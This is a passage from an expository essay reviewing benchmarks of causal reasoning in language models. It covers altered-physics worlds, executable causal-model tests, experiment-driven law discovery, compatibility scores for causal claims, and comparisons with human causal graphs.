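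The question about orbits is also doubtful. A marble starts one metre from the sphere it circles, and Zhang's answer puts it 0.55 metres away after 60 seconds. But under ordinary gravity a marble in a smaller orbit moves faster, so its distance and speed can't both shrink by 1% a second. If instead a steady drag of 1% a second acts on the marble, the orbit shrinks by about 2% a second, to 0.30 metres. The observations include no figures for the orbit that would show which answer is right. This question could account for up to 14 of the 23 wrong ratios, which leaves at least nine from the pendulum, the tea and the wheel.

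Five trials per model are too few to rank the models. Even 0 passes in 15 trials is weaker evidence than it looks, since models that passed 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 15.

### Self-review and AI judges

The model found few of its mistakes in the review stage. When it had made an error in the first three stages, it reported none in five of six trials in the $F = mv$ world, seven of nine in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in Decay World. The review questions may partly explain this. They covered whether the model had switched frameworks, used outside concepts or made predictions that didn't follow from its rules. A model whose only error was leaving out a rule could truthfully answer no to all three.

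Two AI judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, marked every answer. In each world they disagreed on more than a quarter of their verdicts, so a human auditor settled the disagreements. This is how often each judge matched the auditor in the first audited round for each world:

| World | Disagreements | Claude judge correct | GPT judge correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
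| $F = mv$ | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The judge that did better on Aristotle did worse on the other two worlds, so a researcher who compared them only on Aristotle would have chosen the wrong judge for the others. In 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts on Decay World, the GPT judge flagged banned words that weren't in the answer or words that weren't on the banned list. Six of the 18 verdicts matched the auditor's, so at least four must have been right for the wrong reason. The auditor looked only at disagreements and would have missed mistakes that both judges made.

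### Writing a causal model that a program can run

Scoring needs no judge if a computer can execute the answer. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) contains 1,300 problems of this kind. Each has six to ten true-or-false variables. Three are starting variables, and a hidden formula determines each of the others using "and", "or", "not" and two further operations. A language model receives tables of values, most of them recorded with certain variables held fixed, and has to write a formula for every non-starting variable.

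Here is a much smaller invented example. Let $F$ mean that people burn fuel, $C$ that carbon dioxide reaches the air and $W$ that the planet warms. Suppose that in every table all three are true or all three are false. Two sets of formulas fit:

| | Chain | Separate causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula for $C$ | $C = F$ | $C = F$ |
| Formula for $W$ | $W = C$ | $W = F$ |
| Warming if people burn fuel but $C$ is set to false | No | Yes |

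The last row is the carbon-capture question. The tables couldn't separate the two answers, but the intervention does.

ReplaySCM's scoring works the same way. A program sets the fixed variables to their assigned values, copies the starting variables from the table and computes the rest from the submitted formulas. The wording of the formulas doesn't affect the score. Under the strictest score, an answer passes only if it reproduces every value in the tables given to the model and in eight tables with new interventions.

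Batzoglou varied how much information the models were given in advance. Some problems listed the variables in causal order, some left out the order, and some also left out which were the starting variables. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of answers that fitted all the tables the model was given, and the second is the percentage that also passed every new intervention.

| | Order given | Order hidden | Starting variables hidden too |
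| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 / 34 | 63 / 29 | 8 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 / 29 | 42 / 16 | 2 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 / 26 | 18 / 12 | 4 / 3 |
| Search program | 98 / 60 | 90 / 54 | 95 / 56 |

The search program tries formulas until it finds a set that fits the tables. It nearly always succeeded, yet many of its answers failed on the new interventions, so more than one answer often fitted the tables. In one problem, GPT-5.4's formula fitted every table but gave the wrong value under a new intervention when four particular variables were all false. That combination had never occurred in the rows that tested the formula, so the tables couldn't have shown what the value should be.

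Batzoglou added tables to 100 of the problems until the tables ruled out every wrong answer that models or search programs had found. After that, every language-model answer that fitted the tables also passed the new interventions. The models still had trouble finding any set of formulas that fitted, and they still did worse when the order was hidden.

GPT-5.4 was good at finding individual links. With the order hidden, its F1 score for links was 0.89, but it found the complete set in only 28% of problems. It identified all the direct causes of a given variable 74% of the time. In a problem with five such variables, if mistakes were independent, it would get the whole set right about $0.742^5$, or 22%, of the time. The 28% rate therefore isn't evidence that the model had trouble joining links together, beyond its mistakes on individual variables.

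The models did far better when they were given a causal model to start from. In another version, they received a working set of formulas and had to write a different set that also fitted the tables, then name an intervention that would distinguish the two. With the order hidden, Gemini managed this in 95% of problems, though it had found a fitting set on its own in only 11% of the same problems. This agrees with the earlier evidence that language models reason well from links stated in a question. The models had to answer without running code. An AI agent that could write its own search program might do much better, but its score would be weaker evidence of what it can work out unaided.

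### Discovering laws by experiment

Zhang and Batzoglou both gave the models fixed evidence, but other researchers let the models run experiments. One such test, NewtonBench, alters known laws of physics. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes 27 versions of the task in each of 12 areas. It also describes two scores, one for whether the submitted formula matches the altered law, ignoring constants, and one for how well the formula predicts.

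*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) moves further from textbook physics, using 22 worlds with features such as invisible particles, an extra dimension and forces that reverse over time. A model places particles, observes how they move, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It must do well on both to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts, while GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. Both models struggled most in worlds with hidden structure.

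Wiemann and colleagues argue that a model can predict well without explaining equally well. The stronger evidence comes from letting the models run more experiments. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't, as if it were adjusting the numbers in a law it had already settled on. Claude Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to the 16-round limit. GPT-5.5 also had the smallest prediction errors of the 11 models, while Claude had the highest explanation score, but this is weak evidence because Claude scored 0.61 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, with a margin of about 0.03 on each. A single Claude model judged the explanations, and Zhang's results are a reason to want a second judge.

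*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 more recent models a harder version of the test. It put them in simulated rooms, 14 of which had one altered physical law each. The models could push and throw objects and build tools, but were told only to explore freely and report what they learned. A report counted as a discovery if it stated the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did.

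One of GPT-6 Astra's experiments is a good example of causal reasoning. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping to the opposite one. To find out which, GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls. Both would stay red if balls swap colours and turn blue if they flip, and both stayed red.

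More often, it stopped before it had the whole law. In one room, it established that certain red balls attracted each other but not how the force changed with distance. It passed the check on evidence in 97.6% of its reports but gave the full law in only 19%. Claude Opus 5 gave the correct law in 16.7% of runs but did not have enough evidence in any run.

These figures measure initiative as well as ability. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. The check on evidence also covers every claim in a report, so a model that makes more claims has more chances to fail. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the only two models to pass that check more than a fifth of the time were also OpenAI's. That doesn't prove bias, but a judge from another developer would make the comparison more convincing.

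### Running an explanation instead of grading it

A rubric can reward correct links without testing whether they produce the right result together. A grader who counted links would have given GPT-5.4 high marks on many ReplaySCM problems where its formulas failed. Clear writing can also mislead a grader. In one problem, GPT-5.4 wrote a set of formulas that was shorter than the true set but failed on a new intervention. In another, Grok 4 wrote a set that was more than twice as long as necessary but passed every test.

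These tests measure whether a system can build a causal model from evidence and use it. They reveal much less about the causal models it may already have. To succeed in Decay World, a system has to find the new rule, remember it and avoid using the old one. It could fail at any of these and still understand real physics well. A physicist used to thinking in terms of energy might make the same mistake with the spinning wheel.

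The slip may even be evidence of an older model at work. To get 121 instead of 73, a system has to connect the loss of energy to the speed of the wheel through a square root. But it could do that with one memorised rule about spinning objects, so a single slip doesn't show that its physics is connected. A set of slips could show more, just as Veronica's wrong answers about the earth did. If a system believes that energy falls by 1% a second everywhere, its mistakes should follow a pattern:

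| Situation | Decay World's answer | Answer if energy decays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum released at 10°, after 30 seconds | 7.4° | 8.6° |
| Sealed tea at 400 K, after 60 seconds | 219 K | 219 K |
| Wheel at 200 radians per second, after 100 seconds | 73 | 121 |

A model that gave all three answers in the last column would be wrong about Decay World but consistent in its use of energy. A model that used energy for the wheel and an unrelated formula for the pendulum would look more like it was applying local rules. Zhang counted the wrong ratios but did not test whether they agreed with one another. Zhang has published all the responses, so someone else could run that test.

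## Whether separate causal claims fit into one model

A tester can check whether a system's causal claims agree with one another without knowing which of them are true. Suppose a system says that burning fuel adds carbon dioxide to the air and that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but denies that burning fuel affects temperature. At least one of these claims is almost certainly wrong. A system with an integrated causal model should rarely contradict itself like this, even if its model was false.

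Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, turned this idea into two scores, one for yes-or-no claims about pairs of variables and one for claims about the size of each effect. The scores are meant for subjects such as medicine and economics, where experiments that would reveal the true causes are often impossible or too expensive.

### Rules for yes-or-no claims

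For every pair of variables, the system says whether one affects the other, in which direction, and whether the two have a common cause. "Affects" covers any effect, whether direct or through other variables. The answers form a graph with an arrow for each claimed effect and a two-headed arrow for each claimed common cause. Jahn and Janzing give three conditions for the claims to fit into one causal model:

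- No cycles: following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.
- Effects carry through: if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C.
- Common causes match: if the graph shows something influencing both A and B, the system must also say that A and B have a common cause.

For example, a system that says national wealth increases both chocolate eating and the number of Nobel laureates must also say that the two have a common cause. Wealth is a hidden cause here because it doesn't appear in the question about chocolate and laureates.

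The rules can fail in real systems. Effects may not carry through if A raises C by one route and lowers it equally by another. A correct account of how air conditioning and warming reinforce each other would break the ban on cycles, because it describes a feedback loop. The usual remedy is to give each variable a date, as Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) describe in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*. This year's temperature can then affect next year's emissions without forming a cycle.

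### Counting the edits

The incompatibility score is the smallest number of arrows that someone would have to add or remove to satisfy all three rules. These are the scores for some possible sets of claims about wealth, chocolate and laureates, none of which includes a common cause:

| Claimed effects | Problem | Cheapest repair | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth affects chocolate and laureates | Chocolate and laureates need a common cause | Add the common cause, or remove either arrow | 1 |
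| Wealth affects chocolate, and chocolate affects laureates | Wealth should affect laureates too | Remove either arrow | 1 |
| Wealth affects chocolate, chocolate affects laureates, and laureates affect wealth | The arrows form a cycle | Remove any two arrows | 2 |

In the last row, removing one arrow would break the cycle but leave two arrows whose effects don't carry through.

The repair with the fewest edits may not make the claims correct. Correcting the claims in the second row takes three edits: removing the arrow from chocolate to laureates, adding one from wealth to laureates, and adding a common cause. A single edit could instead remove the arrow from wealth to chocolate, but that would leave only the false claim that chocolate affects laureates.

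The rule about common causes also mishandles causal chains. Suppose a system says that fuel affects carbon dioxide, carbon dioxide affects temperature, and fuel affects temperature, with no common causes. If we ignore the heat of the fires, this is correct, because fuel affects temperature only through carbon dioxide. But the graph shows fuel influencing both carbon dioxide and temperature, so the rule requires a common cause for that pair. The correct chain therefore scores 1, the same as the contradictory claims at the start of this section. A better rule would accept the answer with or without a common cause, because fuel would be one if it also warmed the planet by a separate route.

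Finding the smallest number of edits can take impractically long for large graphs, so Jahn and Janzing use a faster method that fixes cycles first, then missing effects, then common causes. It may overestimate the number but never underestimates it. On random graphs with deliberate errors, the score rose with the number of errors. It was close to the true number for small or sparse graphs and too high for large, dense ones. Jahn and Janzing attribute the overestimates to the faster method, but the flaw with chains may contribute.

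### Claims about the size of an effect

A system may instead estimate how much each variable affects each later one. Jahn and Janzing measure effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much a variable typically varies. An effect of 0.5 means that raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the outcome by half a standard deviation.

In their example, three variables all correlate with one another at 0.5, and someone claims that every effect is also 0.5. Call the variables literacy, income and happiness, in that causal order. The matrix $A$ holds the claims, with causes in columns and outcomes in rows. The formula $I - A^{-1}$ turns these total effects into direct ones, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A^{-1}$ is the inverse of $A$:

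$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad I - A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The total effect of literacy on happiness is 0.5. Half of that, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, goes through income, which leaves a direct effect of 0.25.

Any complete set of numerical claims that follows one causal order produces exactly one model in this way, so the claims can't contradict one another outright. Jahn and Janzing therefore score how plausible the resulting model is. They assume that hidden causes should usually have less left to explain in the whole model than in the pairs viewed separately, because the whole model includes variables that the pairs leave out. For each pair, let $u$ be the part of the correlation that the claimed effect leaves unexplained, and $w$ the part that the whole model leaves unexplained.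 The compatibility score is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(u^2 - w^2\right)$$

In the example, each claimed effect equals the correlation, so $u$ is zero for every pair. But in the whole model, literacy also raises both income and happiness, which adds $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ to the correlation between them. The model would therefore predict a correlation of 0.625. To bring it down to the observed 0.5, some hidden factor would have to cancel exactly 0.125. The other two pairs have nothing left over, so the score is

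$$0 - (-0.125)^2 \approx -0.016$$

The claims count the same correlation twice because they attribute all of the correlation between income and happiness to income, although literacy must account for some of it. If the claimed effect of income on happiness were one third instead, the pair alone would leave one sixth unexplained. Literacy would account for exactly that sixth, and the score would be $(1/6)^2$, or about $+0.028$.

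Anyone who reports every correlation as an effect can never score above zero, because $u$ is zero for every pair. Jahn and Janzing treat a negative score as evidence against a set of claims. In their simulations, most sets of true claims scored above zero, and positive scores became rarer as they added errors. A few sets of true claims still scored below zero, so a negative score doesn't prove that a set contains an error.

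### Seven facts about countries

Jahn and Janzing tested language models from six developers on seven variables measured in 179 countries: population density, literacy, income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. The models received descriptions of the variables and a table of their correlations. They put the variables in causal order, then estimated the effect of one variable on the other in each of the 21 pairs.

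More capable models tended to score higher, but many still had negative average scores. Random numbers with the same spread as the models' answers scored above zero, which suggests that the models' errors followed a pattern. The models may have relied too heavily on the correlations they were given, but Jahn and Janzing don't test that explanation.

The advantage of stronger models may also depend on the subject. In a January 2026 preprint of the same paper, Jahn and Janzing used a different set of five variables, including child mortality and women's years of schooling. Gemma, a small Google model, scored highest, and some models' claims scored worse than random ones.

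In the yes-or-no version, each model answered questions about the same seven variables in ten runs. Only one of the resulting graphs satisfied every rule, and it linked every pair of variables. Jahn and Janzing then looked only at graphs with at most two-thirds of the possible arrows. Stronger models again tended to do better, and the best graph, from Claude Opus 4.6, needed four edits. It had 11 arrows for effects and 14 for common causes.

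Some of the contradictions may come from the instructions, which told the models to report an effect only if an intervention would change the outcome "significantly", and a common cause only if it explained most of the correlation. If literacy has an effect of 0.4 on income and income has an effect of 0.4 on happiness, literacy's effect on happiness through income is only 0.16. A model following the instructions could reasonably call the first two effects significant but not the third, and lose a point as a result.

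The models also answered all the questions in one conversation, so they could have kept their claims consistent by looking back at earlier ones.

### Why "everything affects everything" passes

Once a graph has no cycles, it can break the other two rules only by missing an arrow, and a graph with an arrow and a common cause for every pair of variables has none missing. A system could therefore put the seven variables in any order, say that each one affects all the later ones, add a common cause for every pair, and get a perfect score. All 5,040 possible orders pass, although they differ on the direction of many effects.

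A system that denied every effect and every common cause would also pass, because the yes-or-no score ignores the correlations. Its answers would leave the strong correlation between sanitation and life expectancy (0.82) unexplained. Jahn and Janzing say that compatibility should never be the only measure of quality, and that a good score should also reflect how informative the claims are.

More informative claims can also be compatible but false. Suppose a system says that chocolate makes countries wealthy, that chocolate also produces laureates, and that wealth and laureates have a common cause. These claims are compatible because they are the true claims with wealth and chocolate swapped, and the rules depend only on the pattern of arrows. Numerical claims have the same weakness. In the example where every correlation is 0.5, swapping the three variables would not change the score.

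### Graphs with too many links

Language models often propose too many causal links. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* tested 12 open-weight models on six published causal graphs. For every pair of variables, the models judged in both directions whether one directly causes the other, using five styles of question. In 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, the share of true links that the model found was higher than the share of its proposed links that were true.

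The imbalance was greatest on a medical graph with 186 variables. The five larger models found an average of 48% of its links, but fewer than 2% of the links they proposed were in the published graph. This is hard to avoid in sparse graphs, where few of the possible links are real. If 100 of 10,000 possible links are real, a model that proposes half of those and 28% of the rest will propose 50 true links and 2,772 false ones.

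The models were more likely to propose a false link when the two variables were causally related in some other way:

| Relation in the published graph | Answers that A directly causes B | False answers with stated confidence of 80% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A affects B only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Neither of these | 28.2% | 78.4% |

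The result in the first row may be partly due to asking about one pair of variables at a time. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, point out that even a perfect expert can't tell whether a cause is direct without knowing which other variables are in the graph. For the chain from fuel to carbon dioxide to trapped heat to temperature, an expert who considered only one pair at a time would draw six links instead of three, but would still put the variables in the right order.

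This can't explain most of the false links. If the models had been answering whether A has any effect on B, they should have said yes to nearly all the indirect pairs, but they said yes to only 40%. It also doesn't explain why they reversed true links or linked pairs in the last row, and those errors make up almost nine in ten of the false links.

The researchers also gave four of the models a choice between A causing B, B causing A, and no direct link. This stopped the models from claiming both directions at once, but it didn't reliably make their graphs more accurate. Llama 3.3 went from finding 8% of the true links to 80%, but its graphs became less accurate overall because it added so many false ones. How readily a model asserts a causal link can evidently depend heavily on the form of the question.

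The published graphs contain some judgment calls, so a few of the "false" links may be defensible. The models had between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### How people's graphs compare

People also report more links when they consider one pair at a time. In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) asked 195 people how four kinds of lamp work. Some drew a graph of the parts. Others answered questions such as whether the bulb would still light if someone removed the cord, and the researchers turned their answers into graphs.

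| | Drew a graph | Answered questions about pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of links | 4.69 | 6.96 |
| True links found | 54% | 75% |
| Absent links wrongly included | 12% | 18% |

The questions produced more false links, even though the researchers removed a direct link whenever a chain already connected the same parts. The resulting graphs were still better overall because the gain in true links outweighed the extra errors. People made fewer false claims than the language models, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the people saw diagrams of everyday objects with a description of each part.

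People also contradict themselves. Vashishtha and colleagues had 15 people with technical training but no training in causal analysis build small causal graphs. Questions about pairs of variables led to cycles in two of the four graphs, while questions about three variables at a time led to none. The comparison is biased towards the three-variable questions, because the researchers settled tied votes by consulting the correct graph.

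People make errors about causal chains that resemble those of language models. Ambuehl and colleagues describe experiments in which people learning about a chain from X to Y to Z often added a false direct link from X to Z. The review suggests that people tend to judge links one at a time and combine them into a larger picture that can be incoherent. This is close to the local-rules view of language models.

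It is also hard to find out what causal graph a person has in mind. In one experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people learned about three variables over 100 rounds, then listed what they believed would happen under each intervention and drew a causal graph. The lists predicted their choices well, but the drawings predicted neither their choices nor their lists. Scoring causal diagrams with a rubric may therefore not measure the model a person uses to make decisions.

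A factor list is easy to turn into a graph, but readers often disagree about how the steps of a longer written explanation connect. Another study in the review asked people what had caused inflation to rise, and two assistants independently turned each answer into a graph. When one assistant drew a link, the other drew it too 77% of the time, but they produced identical graphs for only 51% of answers. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, the other's graph matched it only 21% of the time.

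People may also give different answers when asked again. Klintwall, Bellander and Cervin (2021), in *Perceived Causal Problem Networks*, had 231 people with symptoms of depression rate which of their problems caused which others, then repeat the ratings in the same session. The average correlation between the two sets was only 0.53 for individual links, but 0.81 for each problem's centrality, a measure of how much it contributed to the others. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of their main problem, but a less stable idea of exactly what it caused.

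Klintwall and colleagues had to limit each problem to three causes and make the percentages add up to 100. In earlier trials without the percentage limit, some people said that almost every problem was entirely caused by every other one. People as well as language models can claim that everything affects everything.

Jahn and Janzing intend their scores for human experts as well, but they tested only language models, so there are no human scores to compare with the models'. A fair comparison would also have to separate contradictions from random variation. If someone's answers about single links change from one attempt to the next, some will contradict each other by chance even if they come from one causal model.

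A tester could reduce this problem by asking about each pair several times in different words and checking only the most common answers for contradictions. Any remaining contradictions would be stronger evidence that the system was using separate rules. But repetition wouldn't remove errors that the system makes however the question is worded. Keeping only the links that the larger open-weight models affirmed in at least four of five styles of question cut the number of links in their graphs by 45%, yet about two-thirds of the remaining links were false.
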